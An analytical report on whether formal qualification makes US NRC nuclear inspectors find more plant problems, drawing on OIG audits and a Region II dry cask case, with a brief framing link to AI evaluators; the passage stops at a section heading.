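# Does Formal Qualification Improve Nuclear Inspection Quality? The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Evaluators

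## How inspectors qualify, and what stands between a problem and a reported finding

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants in the United States. Its inspectors look for places where a plant's equipment, procedures or staff fall short of legal requirements or the plant's own standards. Before inspectors may work alone, they must complete training and supervised practice, pass an examination, and then receive a senior manager's certification. The NRC expects this process to produce competent inspectors, but it is hard to test whether it makes them find more problems, because nobody has a complete list of a plant's problems. AI evaluators, the people and teams who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, hidden goals or other flaws, usually lack such a list too.

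### Who inspects, and who checks the inspectors

The United States had 94 operating reactors at 54 plants in 2025, according to *Nuclear Power* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The NRC has overseen reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. Every plant gets the same core of "baseline" inspections, and plants with worrying results get additional ones.

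Resident inspectors do the daily inspections. The NRC stations at least two of them at each operating plant, where they walk through the buildings, watch the control room and respond to events. Regional inspectors travel from four regional offices, alone or in teams, and specialise in engineering, fire protection, radiation, security or emergency planning. According to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* page, headquarters staff maintain the inspection programme and inspect the plants' suppliers. They also fill in when a region is short-staffed.

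The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, put baseline inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, only roughly one person's working year. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut baseline hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC fact sheet *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

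Two bodies check the NRC's work. The Office of the Inspector General (OIG) sits within the agency but audits and investigates it independently. Its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025), for instance, covered how the agency tracks who is qualified. GAO answers to Congress, and its 2025 review followed questions in a House report about whether financial pressure was affecting plant safety. Such reviews can establish whether the NRC follows its own rules, but they are weaker evidence of how many problems inspectors overlook, because measuring that would take a second, better search of the same plant.

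### From an observation to a finding

When an inspector sees a puddle under a pump, it is at first only an observation. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), the manual chapter on sorting inspection results, sets out how an observation becomes a reported finding. An observation that might affect safety or security and may deserve follow-up becomes an "issue of concern". The inspector then decides whether the issue is a "performance deficiency", meaning that the licensee (the company that holds the plant's licence) failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Only a performance deficiency that is more than minor counts as a finding and goes into the inspection report.

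The NRC then grades the finding by colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. Nearly all findings are Green. The inspection procedure that yielded the most findings checks how well plants identify and fix their own problems. It produced 972 findings over ten years, and NRC staff counted 12 of them as White.

The NRC gives some violations a numbered severity level instead of a colour. It does this when a violation had actual consequences, was wilful or hindered the NRC's work. It also uses severity levels for dry cask storage, where a plant keeps used fuel in sealed casks on an outdoor pad, because the colour system does not apply there.

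A problem can go unreported even after an inspector has seen it. Plants must correct minor violations, but inspectors do not routinely write them up. The NRC can also stop pursuing an issue when the underlying rule is ambiguous, resolving it would take considerable staff effort, and the result would be no worse than Green or the equivalent severity level.

The criteria that separate minor deficiencies from more-than-minor ones changed in May 2026. Until then, inspectors had to judge such things as whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". The manual did not define the phrase, and the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* acknowledges that staff with similar training and experience could read such wording differently. The new criteria mostly require an actual impact. *NRC Calibrates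 Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a guide to the change by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a deficiency in a safety system that stayed able to do its job throughout. The deficiency is now minor unless the system needed repairs, temporary measures or new analysis to stay able to do its job, in which case the finding is Green. An inspector who found a harmless calculation error in April 2026 might well have reported a Green finding, but probably would not have done so for the same error in June.

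### How an inspector qualifies

Qualification has three stages. In the first, trainees work through "journals", which are lists of reading, classes and on-site tasks that a supervisor signs off. The first journal, the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025), takes most people several months. It leads to a basic certificate. Trainees with this certificate may do limited inspection work under close supervision but are not expected to reach conclusions alone. Two further journals cover general inspection skills and a technical speciality. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) allows 24 months for the whole programme.

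The candidate then goes before an oral board of at least three people, including a manager. The candidate's immediate supervisor may not chair it. The session takes about two hours. Under the rules, the board should ask few technical questions and avoid long tests of recall, so members mostly describe situations and ask what the candidate would do. If the board is satisfied, a senior manager certifies the inspector, who may then do the full range of inspections independently.

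Describing situations to candidates and asking how they would respond seems a sensible way to examine judgement. It tests detection much less directly, because whoever describes the situation has already noticed most of what matters, so a candidate could handle every scenario well and still miss a corroded bolt during an inspection.

Resident inspectors in a newer programme take a different final test, one closer to the real work. Before the test, a supervisor watches the trainee at a plant and judges, among other things, whether the trainee can identify issues that need follow-up. In the test, the trainee performs selected tasks under pressure in a simulated setting, before at least three current or former resident inspectors. The programme's rules define success as performing tasks to a standard, but do not require candidates to find a minimum share of known problems.

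The third stage is refresher training, which reactor inspectors must complete every three years. Those who let it lapse must complete it before they inspect alone again.

People with relevant experience can take a shorter route. A branch chief may accept earlier work or training in place of parts of the inspector programme, with a written justification, and a more senior manager may ask for an examination to confirm it. For some other staff, such as licence reviewers and project managers, a branch chief can review what the person knows and recommend qualification with no further activity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

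### Training, experience, skill and the credential

People often use "qualified" to mean that someone has training, experience, skill or a credential. Training is what someone has been taught or has practised, and experience is the work they have done. The NRC defines skill as a demonstrated ability to perform tasks successfully on the job. The credential is the formal proof, which for an NRC inspector is a memorandum in the agency's records.

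Formal qualification usually accompanies expertise and experience, but not always. The NRC lets technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors support an inspection, provided a qualified inspector guides them. Such an expert may know more about the equipment than anyone else present. An inspector who misses a refresher deadline immediately loses the right to work alone, though presumably their skill is unchanged. Someone who passed the board last week is fully qualified but has very little independent experience.

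If qualified inspectors find more problems, the reason may be their training, an examination that kept out people who would have been poor at the job, or simply more experience, rather than the credential itself. The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If training explains the difference, an agency could keep the training and drop the examination with little loss. More classes will not help if the difference comes from screening.

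The NRC monitors its qualification programme through board results, feedback forms and comments from regional representatives. None of these measures how many problems inspectors miss, so they do not settle whether qualification improves inspection quality. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the decision that approved the inspection cuts, the commissioners asked staff to consider a formal process for periodically assessing whether inspector training is effective. This suggests that the agency did not already have a good one.

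### Four factors behind every count of findings

The path from a problem to a reported finding can be written as a multiplication:

reported findings = problems present × coverage × recognition rate × recording rate

Coverage is the share of existing problems that lie in what the inspector looks at. The recognition rate is the share of those that the inspector sees as problems, and the recording rate is the share of recognised problems that become reported findings. This report uses the formula for bookkeeping, but the NRC does not use it. The formula holds by definition because each rate is a share of what remained after the previous step, as long as the count excludes false alarms and problems that came to light without an inspector. The second exclusion matters in practice because the NRC separates findings that its inspectors identified from those that the plant's own staff identified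 and those that were "self-revealed", for example when a pipe visibly failed.

Suppose a plant has 100 problems. Inspectors look at 40 of them, recognise half of those, and report half of what they recognise, which makes 10 findings. The next year they report 5. The table gives four ways this drop could have happened.

| What changed | Problems present | Coverage | Recognition rate | Recording rate | Findings | Problems no inspector recognised |
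|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 100 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 80 |
| The plant became safer | 50 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 40 |
| Inspectors looked at less | 100 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 90 |
| Inspectors noticed less | 100 | 40% | 25% | 50% | 5 | 90 |
| The reporting threshold rose | 100 | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5 | 80 |

Anyone who sees only the findings column cannot tell the safer plant from the weaker inspection. A flat count can mislead as well. If the 38 percent cut in hours reduced coverage in proportion, recognition would have to rise from 50 to about 81 percent just to keep findings where they were. A very successful training reform would then look like no change. (The real loss of coverage is probably smaller, since the NRC says it cut most where inspections had found little.)

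Qualification most plausibly affects recognition. Coverage depends heavily on the inspection programme, which sets the hours and the number of samples. In 2026, for example, NRC staff proposed reducing the range for fire protection from 16–24 samples to 12–20. Inspectors still choose where to look, though, and better-trained ones may choose better. Recording depends on the screening criteria and on managers, but training also affects it and can reduce the number of findings. After 2013 the NRC gave its regions guidance and training to help them interpret the more-than-minor threshold consistently. NRC staff name this as one of many reasons why Green findings began to fall in 2015. The training may have worked as intended, even though the drop in findings could be misread as a sign that it failed.

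The rest of the record on Green findings is just as hard to interpret. Staff also cite a 2019 rewrite of the examples of minor issues and a 2017 change in the rules on imposing new requirements on existing plants, and they attribute the 2020 low to the pandemic's disruption of inspections. Self-revealed findings are a rough check because they depend much less on inspectors noticing problems. They fell by between a quarter and a half over twenty years. Findings that NRC inspectors identified fell far more steeply between 2015 and 2020 and then rebounded more strongly. Plants are unlikely to have become that much safer and then that much less safe in under a decade, so most of the swing probably came from changes in inspection.

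There is decent evidence that plants improved over the longer run. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half their early-2000s rate, and the yearly number of events that could have been steps towards a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. The NRC's staff relied on these figures more than on Green findings when they proposed cutting inspections, which seems right.

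In a more recent case, the NRC counted 64 security findings in 2025, down 48 percent from 2024. A lapse in government funding paused inspections that year, so coverage fell. The agency also points to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a shift in how it inspects. The total alone is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

### What good evidence would need

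A confounder is something that changed together with qualification and could itself explain the result. The pandemic would confound any comparison of inspectors from 2019 with inspectors from 2020. The 2026 reforms are about to create several more confounders. Resident inspectors will take over some work from regional specialists, with new training as needed, while total inspection hours fall and the threshold for a finding rises. If findings drop in those areas, either the loss of specialists or safer plants could explain the change.

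A convincing test would use a known number of problems, so that researchers could count the ones inspectors missed. The inspectors would visit comparable sites, or preferably the same one, with the same hours and reporting rules, and would differ only in qualification. This last condition is the hardest to meet because qualified inspectors usually also have more experience. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning half of a group of similar recruits to the qualification programme, then having both halves search for the same faults.

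The test would also need many inspectors and many faults. If it compared only two inspectors, and the qualified one found 14 of 20 known faults while the unqualified one found 10, the result would be weak evidence, because a gap that size would often arise by chance and two people differ in many ways besides their qualifications. Operating reactors are a poor place for such a test because a fault planted in a safety system would be a hazard.

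## Whether inspectors' qualifications are complete, recorded and up to date

Between 2021 and 2026 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) published four audits that dealt at least partly with inspector qualification. The auditors found missing records, informal tracking of refresher training and, in one speciality, very few qualified people. They mostly checked whether staff had met the requirements and whether the agency could prove it. None of the audits measured whether qualified inspectors find more of a plant's problems, although the one on nuclear material accounting contains a relevant anecdote.

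### Who is qualified, and who can prove it

The NRC Office of the Inspector General had repeatedly found qualification problems in earlier work, including resident inspectors in the agency's Atlanta-based Region II who inspected spent fuel storage without the required qualification. For its 2025 audit, the office therefore selected 148 staff whose jobs required a qualification and looked for their records. It found records for 85 of them, or 57 percent, in the agency's two main systems. Division directors provided proof for another 15 and said that 41 were still in training, but nobody could produce a record for the remaining 7.

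The 57 percent figure overstates the problem because it includes trainees. Without them, the agency could document the qualifications of 100 of 107 people, or about 93 percent. The seven without records had years of technical experience, and the OIG declined to say whether they were qualified.

Neither percentage is a good estimate for NRC inspectors in general. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, using comments from a staff survey to decide which jobs to look at. It consisted of three headquarters divisions, which work on advanced reactors, licence renewals and safety systems, plus security risk analysts in the regions. Many of these people probably review licences rather than inspect plants.

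More worryingly, when headquarters staff filled in on a region's inspections, regional officials confirmed their qualifications by email, telephone or word of mouth, because they had no central database to check. The NRC had eliminated many of its training coordinators in a downsizing project that began in 2015, which left first-line supervisors to do most of the tracking of qualifications. By the time of the audit, the NRC was working on a central system.

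The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Inspections* (2024) had a much smaller sample, but it consisted entirely of inspectors. The audit covered 24 small research reactors, most of them at universities, and the auditors reviewed the files of five people who inspect them. One inspector was exempted from the qualification process because of past experience, but no document showed that anyone had evaluated that experience. In another case, the inspector had not used the required form for claiming credit for earlier work, and two forms lacked the division director's signature. Under the NRC rules in force since June 2025, a branch chief's signature would probably be enough.

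### Keeping a qualification current

The staff survey went to 1,973 people, about two-thirds of the agency, and 519 replied. Of these, 67 percent said they reminded themselves when refresher training was due, 11 percent received automatic emails, and 25 percent got no reminder at all. (People could choose more than one answer.)

The survey's response rate was 26 percent, so these figures could be quite inaccurate. People who were annoyed about training records may have been more likely to answer, and a quarter of respondents held no qualification. Someone who relies on their own calendar may still meet every deadline. The survey asked more useful questions, such as whether people had refreshed their qualifications and whether they knew of colleagues working without the right one, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General did not publish a tally of the answers.

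Many of the companies that the NRC regulates track staff training better than the NRC does. They use commercial software that colour-codes approaching deadlines and emails staff automatically, because they worry that a lapse in training could harm safety.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General could not verify that any of the five research reactor inspectors had met three of the six post-qualification and refresher requirements. The inspectors said they had attended forums with colleagues, carried out joint inspections and read about new licence changes and incidents, but nobody had kept records of these activities. Some managers told the auditors that they relied on joint inspections and on-the-job practice to keep inspectors proficient, and that tracking the rest was unnecessary.

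Neither the managers nor the auditors offered evidence on whether the managers' approach worked. The managers may still have a point, since watching a colleague inspect a reactor plausibly improves detection more than taking a course does, though it leaves fewer records.

The rule for cybersecurity inspectors is firmer, but not demanding. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), they must take part in at least one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting. The NRC does not record the meeting, so anyone who misses it cannot catch up later. It also does not require inspectors to retake initial courses when their content changes.

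The NRC has better opportunities for inspectors to learn but makes little use of them. After each cybersecurity inspection, staff hold a forum to discuss the results and invite about 80 people. At the forum the auditors attended, only four of the inspectors present were not required to be there. The NRC's contract with outside specialists also includes quarterly training sessions for inspectors, but because of scheduling problems, the agency had not asked the contractor to develop them.

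### How auditors build their case

An audit finding in an OIG report (a different thing from an inspector's finding at a plant) has four parts: the criterion, which is the rule or standard the agency should meet; the condition, which is what the auditors found; the cause of the difference between them; and the effect, which is why that difference matters. For refresher training in 2025, the criterion came largely from federal internal control standards, under which managers should set up and monitor controls. The auditors found that staff mostly had to remind themselves because there was no central system. As a result, staff might miss information relevant to their jobs.

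The auditors can document the first two parts well. They usually support the effect with reasoning alone, and word it accordingly:

| Audit | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting, 2021 | Some inspectors lack the statistics needed for a thorough inspection | They could miss important items |
| Research reactors, 2024 | The NRC does not consistently track refresher training | Inspectors may lack up-to-date skills |
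| Qualification records, 2025 | Records are scattered across several systems | The agency could overlook gaps in qualification |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 | Refresher requirements are poorly defined | Knowledge gaps could make inspections less effective |

The auditors were right to be cautious. To show that poor tracking *did* weaken inspections, they would need a problem that inspectors had missed and some reason to think that an inspector with up-to-date training would have caught it. Investigators of a single event, such as the OIG team that examined the NRC's oversight of research reactors after an accident at one of them, can get closer to showing this because they start with a known problem.

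But the wording also means that the audit findings cannot support claims about how well inspectors detect problems. The criterion is based on the assumption that refresher training is useful. The finding that the NRC failed to track this training would be correct even if the training did nothing to help inspectors notice problems.

The OIG's overall verdicts have the same limit. In 2026 it called the cybersecurity programme fundamentally robust, but its definition of a robust programme already included qualified inspectors, along with efficient and effective processes and enough resources. In 2021 it called material accounting inspections generally effective because it saw no major safety concerns and no significant trend in violations, the NRC always implemented corrective actions, and inspectors had not skipped any inspections. An inspectorate could meet all four of these criteria and still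 overlook half of all problems.

The audits also suggest that the NRC's data would be an unreliable basis for a better study. Inspectors at the small research reactors identified 21 findings from 2020 to 2022, but staff entered only 10 of them in the NRC's inspection database. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found errors in the recorded hours for 20 of 63 inspections. In the cybersecurity programme, one inspection appeared to have taken 14 hours, compared with the estimate of about 70 in the procedure, because an inspector had charged time to the wrong code. A researcher who compared new and experienced inspectors by findings per hour could get both the findings and the hours badly wrong.

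### Why cybersecurity findings fell

The NRC added cybersecurity to its baseline inspections in 2022. Two qualified inspectors lead each inspection, which involves about a week at the plant. The agency has 24 such inspectors. They average roughly three years' experience, and eight have less than one year. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors identified 339 performance deficiencies, and cybersecurity produced more findings than any other area of security inspection. At about 27 inspections a year, that is a little over three per inspection.

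It is hard to tell how much credit the qualified inspectors deserve, because the audit does not break down findings by who noticed them. Until 2026, two outside contractors joined each team as technical experts. They cannot speak for the NRC, so if a contractor noticed a flaw in a plant's defences, the qualified inspectors would still report it.

Inspectors and plants also disagree about what counts as a deficiency. The guidance lists 147 security controls but gives little detail on how far a plant must go with each. Some companies told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that many findings resulted from this vagueness and from inspectors applying their own interpretations. The companies have an interest in fewer findings, but the auditors watched an inspection and saw the two sides repeatedly discuss how to judge particular controls. Inspectors also wanted more worked examples. The forum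 held after each inspection may lead the region to change a finding's severity or overturn the finding.

So a high number of findings could come from inspectors who notice more or from inspectors who are stricter. A drop is also ambiguous, including the drop in cybersecurity findings since 2022.

Plants may have become more secure, since they had to correct whatever inspectors reported in the first cycle, which should have left less to find in the second. Alternatively, inspectors may have caught a smaller share of the problems. A third of them are new to the work, and the auditors note that inexperienced inspectors may need more time to choose what to examine. That would affect how much they cover, even if they recognize problems as well as experienced inspectors do. Since 1 July 2025, the NRC has also limited cybersecurity inspections to the minimum its procedures allow.

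The July 2025 change cannot explain much of the fall up to September 2025, since it applied to only the last three months of an almost four-year period. Plants probably did improve, but the auditors also report that new issues kept emerging at each site, so there were still issues to find, though nobody knows how many.

The NRC's cybersecurity staff already keep a dashboard of all inspection findings. If they matched the findings to each team's experience, they could check whether newer inspectors report fewer problems at similar plants. Differences in strictness would still make the result harder to interpret, but it would be better evidence than the total number of findings.

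### Qualified inspectors who skipped the statistics

Companies that hold enriched uranium or plutonium must account for it so that they can detect loss or theft. Measured and recorded amounts never match exactly, so the accounts rely on statistics, which NRC inspectors are supposed to check. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Material Control and Accounting Inspection Program* (2021), staff told the auditors that inspectors sometimes ignored the statistical parts of an inspection because they did not understand them. One inspector recalled that a predecessor had caught a miscalculation by verifying the company's formula, and said that other inspectors do not look at such things.

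In its 2025 report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General describes the material accounting inspectors of that time as qualified. One staff member who took part in the qualification programme said the statistics class was unclear to them and to others without a background in the subject.

The evidence is thin. It comes from a few interviews and one miscalculation, and the auditors do not say how important the miscalculation was. Still, it is the closest the four audits come to connecting what an inspector knew with what the inspector caught, and the useful knowledge was a specific skill that the credential did not guarantee. Lack of that skill seems to have hurt coverage first, because inspectors who do not understand a calculation leave it out and so have no chance to spot an error in it.

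The OIG recommended better communication between offices, a way to qualify staff sooner, and updated guidance on qualification. None of these recommendations mentions statistics. *Status of Recommendations for the Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lubinski, 2021), the reply from the director of the responsible NRC office, reports progress on all three. Staff were writing in-house training to replace scarce outside courses, and three more inspectors were working towards the qualification. The new training may have taught statistics better, but auditors following up on these recommendations had no particular reason to check.

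### Audits in Canada and at the Energy Department

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Inspection of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) concentrates on inspection guides. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, requires an approved guide for every inspection, with the criteria that inspectors should apply. Auditors checked the regulator's database for 226 inspections over two years and found that only 56 (25 percent) had an approved guide. Another 71 had a draft or pilot version, 61 had none, and the database lacked the information for 38. Inspectors without an approved guide said they had used their professional judgement.

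The auditors did not report whether inspections with approved guides found more violations than the others. If they had, that would be some evidence that guides help, though the inspections covered different subjects. The auditors stated that they had not assessed the regulator's inspection methods, and they did not test the inspectors' own qualifications either.

They tried to check whether inspection reports matched what inspectors had seen, but could not, because the regulator had kept few of the completed guides, checklists and worksheets from the 42 inspections sampled. Senior officials had decided in 2014 that staff should destroy preliminary notes once the final report was out. Without those notes, nobody can work out what share of the problems inspectors recognised made it into the reports.

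The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's page *Auditor General of Canada Reports* (2017) lists all five of the auditors' recommendations as complete by March 2017 and describes them as focused on improving documentation.

The US Department of Energy has a separate Technical Qualification Program for its employees who oversee contractors at defence nuclear facilities, such as the Y-12 site in Tennessee. According to the department's *Y-12 Site Office TQP Reaccreditation Review Team Report* (2013), the programme is meant to determine objectively whether they have the knowledge, skills and abilities for their duties. The department's *General Technical Base Qualification Standard* (2026) sets common competencies for them.

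Reaccreditation adds an outside check on whether the qualification programme is sound, which seems useful. Even if the programme is sound, though, it may be unclear how many of a contractor's faults its graduates would notice.

### Longer qualification or more inspectors

If training improves detection, a longer programme should produce better inspectors, but it also means fewer of them are qualified at any given time. Reactor inspectors have up to 24 months to qualify, and an older Department of Energy procedure gave oversight staff about 18 months. A material accounting qualification can take more than two years.

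That delay contributed to a shortage. The number of qualified material accounting inspectors available in Region II fell by about 38 percent from 2016 to 2020, leaving three assigned to the work and two others who could help when they were free. In late 2019, managers picked four more people to qualify, but the Energy Department taught many of the classes and could not offer them in 2020 because of the pandemic. The remaining inspectors still completed every scheduled safety inspection at the fuel plants in the audit. If the shortage did harm, it probably did so by making inspections more superficial, which the auditors had no way to measure.

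Restricting who may lead an inspection has a similar drawback. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Reports of the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development* (2016), the Canadian regulator had decided that only inspectors could lead inspections, which other technical staff used to lead as well. Site staff at every plant told the auditors that they had too few inspectors, or too few at the level they needed, but senior managers disagreed. The regulator did not complete 62 of 255 inspections as planned, for several reasons that included staffing.

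As a rough calculation, suppose inspectors stay in the job for eight years and contribute nothing until they qualify. With a one-year programme they inspect for seven years, and with a two-year programme for six. If coverage is proportional to inspection time, the second year of training has to raise the recognition rate by about 17 percent to make up for the lost year of inspection. If inspectors leave after four years, it has to raise the rate by 50 percent.

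The real loss is smaller than this because trainees do useful work under supervision. In the newer programme for resident inspectors, apprentices perform basic inspection tasks independently before they fully qualify. Inspectors also tend to check the most important equipment first, so losing the last 10 percent of coverage matters less than losing the first. Still, a long programme looks much better for a stable workforce than for one with high turnover. None of the auditors estimated how much inspectors improve in their second year of training, which one would need to know to decide whether a long programme is worthwhile.

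A subtler problem with small groups is that the same inspectors end up covering several specialities. Two of the three material accounting inspectors in Region II also did other kinds of inspection. An experienced colleague suggested refresher courses in mathematics and statistics for those who inspect material accounting only occasionally.

### What has changed since May 2025

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its reactor oversight and security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. Most of the resulting changes concern how much inspectors examine. In 2025 the agency began guiding them to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions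 to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The March 2026 reforms then eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most safety-relevant parts into others. The reforms left eight procedures with little or no change.

Security inspections changed even more. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to run them with about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors are to assess a plant's security activities as a whole instead of reviewing a list of separate requirements. The staff had also proposed inspecting material accounting at power reactors only "as-needed" instead of every three years, according to the American Nuclear Society's article *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

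The qualification rules have changed less. Under the June 2025 version, managers are to give credit for experience whenever possible, which should get experienced recruits into the field sooner. An agency-wide reorganisation announced in February 2026 (*Nuclear News*, "NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing", 2026) may temporarily make it harder to track who is qualified for what.

Inspectors will also get less practice, because each plant now has a cybersecurity inspection every three years instead of every two, which cuts the yearly total from 27 to 19. With two inspector places on each team and 24 qualified inspectors, the average inspector will do about 1.6 inspections a year, down from about 2.3. Each team will also have one contractor to learn from instead of two.

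The NRC Office of the Inspector General says a lighter schedule should leave the contractor more time for the quarterly training sessions. It recommended that the NRC schedule and record these sessions, and write periodic refresher training into the rules. This seems sensible, particularly for security inspectors who will have to rely less on a list of requirements and more on their own judgement about what looks wrong.

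## Spent fuel inspections before and after qualified inspectors took over

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of inspector qualification comes from the NRC's Region II, which oversees plants in the south-eastern United States. From 2012 to 2020, the region let its resident inspectors check how plants loaded used fuel into dry casks, although they lacked the agency's dry cask qualification. Qualified inspectors took over in January 2021 and soon reported problems, most of which had existed for some time. But they also spent much longer on each inspection and looked at more, which could explain most of the difference in findings.

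### Who inspected the casks, and what training they had

When a reactor's used fuel pool fills up, the plant moves some of the fuel into steel canisters. Workers load a canister, seal and dry it, put it inside a thick outer shell and take it to an outdoor pad. They do this in batches, called loading campaigns. The NRC inspects a plant's first campaign closely, including a rehearsal, and inspects later "repeat" campaigns less closely. Mistakes can matter for a long time, because a canister may stand on the pad for 20 to 60 years before someone has to move the fuel again.

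*Audit of NRC's Oversight of Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Safety* (2011), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, found that the NRC had no formal agency-wide training programme for dry cask inspectors. The auditors interviewed 64 resident inspectors at 45 sites with casks. About 77 percent had no dry cask training, and 22 percent had only very generic training. Seventy percent said they had no hours set aside specifically for these inspections. One said his only information about the casks came from the company he was inspecting.

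Inspectors also disagreed about what the job involved. Inspectors in one region thought they could inspect a storage pad by walking around its edge. Those elsewhere said they had to walk among the casks, partly because birds and squirrels sometimes nest in the cooling vents. The auditors warned that inspections might overlook problems, but did not measure how often they did.

In 2011, Region II used its resident inspectors for routine dry cask inspections, while the other regions sent inspectors from the regional office. At that time, the NRC Office of the Inspector General listed the ordinary reactor inspector programme as one of four usual ways to qualify for dry cask work. NRC rules dated October 2011 then set out a separate dry cask qualification, which the residents lacked. So it seems that a resident could count as qualified in the spring of 2011 and unqualified in 2012 only because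 the rules had changed.

### Nine years without the qualification

Region II tried twice to follow the new rules. In January 2013 it changed its office instruction to require residents who inspected repeat loadings to be qualified for that work. It also drafted a form letter to grant residents a partial qualification based on earlier training and experience. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry* (2023) into these inspections, the region never enforced the instruction, and never finished the letter or used the draft.

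The investigation began after a member of an NRC review team complained about Region II. The investigators interviewed more than 20 people. Every resident inspector they interviewed who had inspected casks in those years reported being unqualified to do so. The region had one qualified inspector, whom it used for plants' first cask loadings. Five senior managers had the authority to make the region follow the policy at some point between 2012 and 2020, but none did. Regional managers said they knew their approach differed from the policy but believed it met the policy's intent. At headquarters, one senior official thought the residents held an interim qualification, and several others did not know the residents were unqualified.

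Some evidence suggests that the residents lacked relevant skill as well as the credential. Several told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they had felt unsure about their first few cask inspections, mainly because they did not know enough. One said the inspection procedure was too general to follow without further training and research, and another described a steep learning curve. But two said they felt proficient after a few inspections, so practice may have made up for some of the missing training. These are self-assessments from a handful of people, who may have over- or underestimated their skill.

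### What the qualified inspectors found

In 2021 and 2022, inspectors carried out 16 inspections of repeat loadings at Region II plants. They issued six violations, which appear in five inspection reports:

| What the plant had failed to do | Rules | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Put the required air flow for the casks' cooling units into its tests | Part 72 (dry storage) | Severity Level IV |
| Justify its view that boiling water in the gap around a canister needed no change to the cask's certificate | Part 72 (dry storage) | Severity Level IV |
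| Set proper criteria for the cask's route and a hatch hoist, and check that its crane testing was adequate | Part 50 (reactors) | Green |
| Put the cask's maximum lifting height, and the locking of its lifting pivots, into site procedures | Part 50 (reactors) | Green |
| Check whether underground safety equipment was still protected along the cask's route after a change to a procedure on buried pipes | Part 50 (reactors) | Green |
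| Put the acceptance criteria for the spent fuel crane into its maintenance procedure | Part 50 (reactors) | Green |

All six received the lowest grade, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General identified no immediate safety concern. An NRC official told the investigators that most of the violations had existed before 2021.

The inspectors also noted at least 12 minor violations or observations. At one plant these included fuel debris in a cask and the calibration of monitors. Another plant had no controls to confirm that the concrete of a storage pad was strong enough. Adding these 12 to the six would be of little use in a comparison with the residents. The investigators took their examples from an internal NRC document and gave no equivalent list for the residents, who may have noticed minor problems too.

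The investigators concluded that the six violations might have come to light earlier. They also wrote that the results help to show the value of using qualified inspectors who follow the approved policies. Being qualified is separate from following the procedure, and Region II's residents probably neither held the qualification nor followed the procedure.

### The residents had about a fifth of the time

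The NRC estimated in its procedure that inspecting a repeat loading would take at least 100 hours. In 2018, Region II's resident inspectors recorded 231 hours for 14 loadings, an average of 16.5 hours each. In 2019, they recorded 273 hours for 12 loadings, an average of 22.8 hours each. These averages are 16.5 and 22.8 percent of the 100-hour minimum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports them as 15 and 20 percent, possibly because it rounded down.

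Some of the inspections took less than 10 hours. One person in Region II said that inspections before 2021 had been nothing more than a walk around the pad. Another was the only resident inspector at the plant during one loading and had to inspect the reactor as well. Someone in a different region who was familiar with the work said that a proper inspection usually takes more than 100 hours, about 80 of them spent watching the plant's staff.

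Hours are an imperfect measure of coverage. According to the NRC's manual, the estimates are for planning, not for judging inspectors. In 2021 and 2022, inspectors in every region recorded about 30 percent fewer hours than the new estimate for loading inspections. NRC staff still judged that the inspectors had met all the requirements, according to Lubinski (2024), in *Annual Report to the Commission on Licensee Performance*. Staff attributed at least part of the gap to the way inspectors recorded their time.

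A shortfall of about 80 percent is much harder to explain this way. In 2021, Region II's managers also had their staff review the earlier inspections. They found that inspections before 2021 had covered one or "possibly" more of five areas: welding, cranes, radiation protection, quality assurance and fuel selection. Since then, inspections have covered all five.

Several things therefore changed at about the same time:

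| | Residents, up to 2020 | Qualified inspectors, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cask qualification | No | Yes |
| Average hours per loading inspection | 16.5 in 2018, 22.8 in 2019 | Probably about 67 |
| Areas covered | One, possibly more | All five |
| Where most inspectors came from | The plant being inspected | NRC headquarters |
| Instructions | Older procedure | Revised procedure, with a guide to the riskiest activities |

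The figure of 67 hours is the 96 hours that an NRC review team had recommended, less 30 percent. It depends on the assumption that the new procedure kept the team's 96 hours. If it did, the qualified inspectors spent about three and a half times as long on each inspection as the residents had.

### Dividing the credit between time and skill

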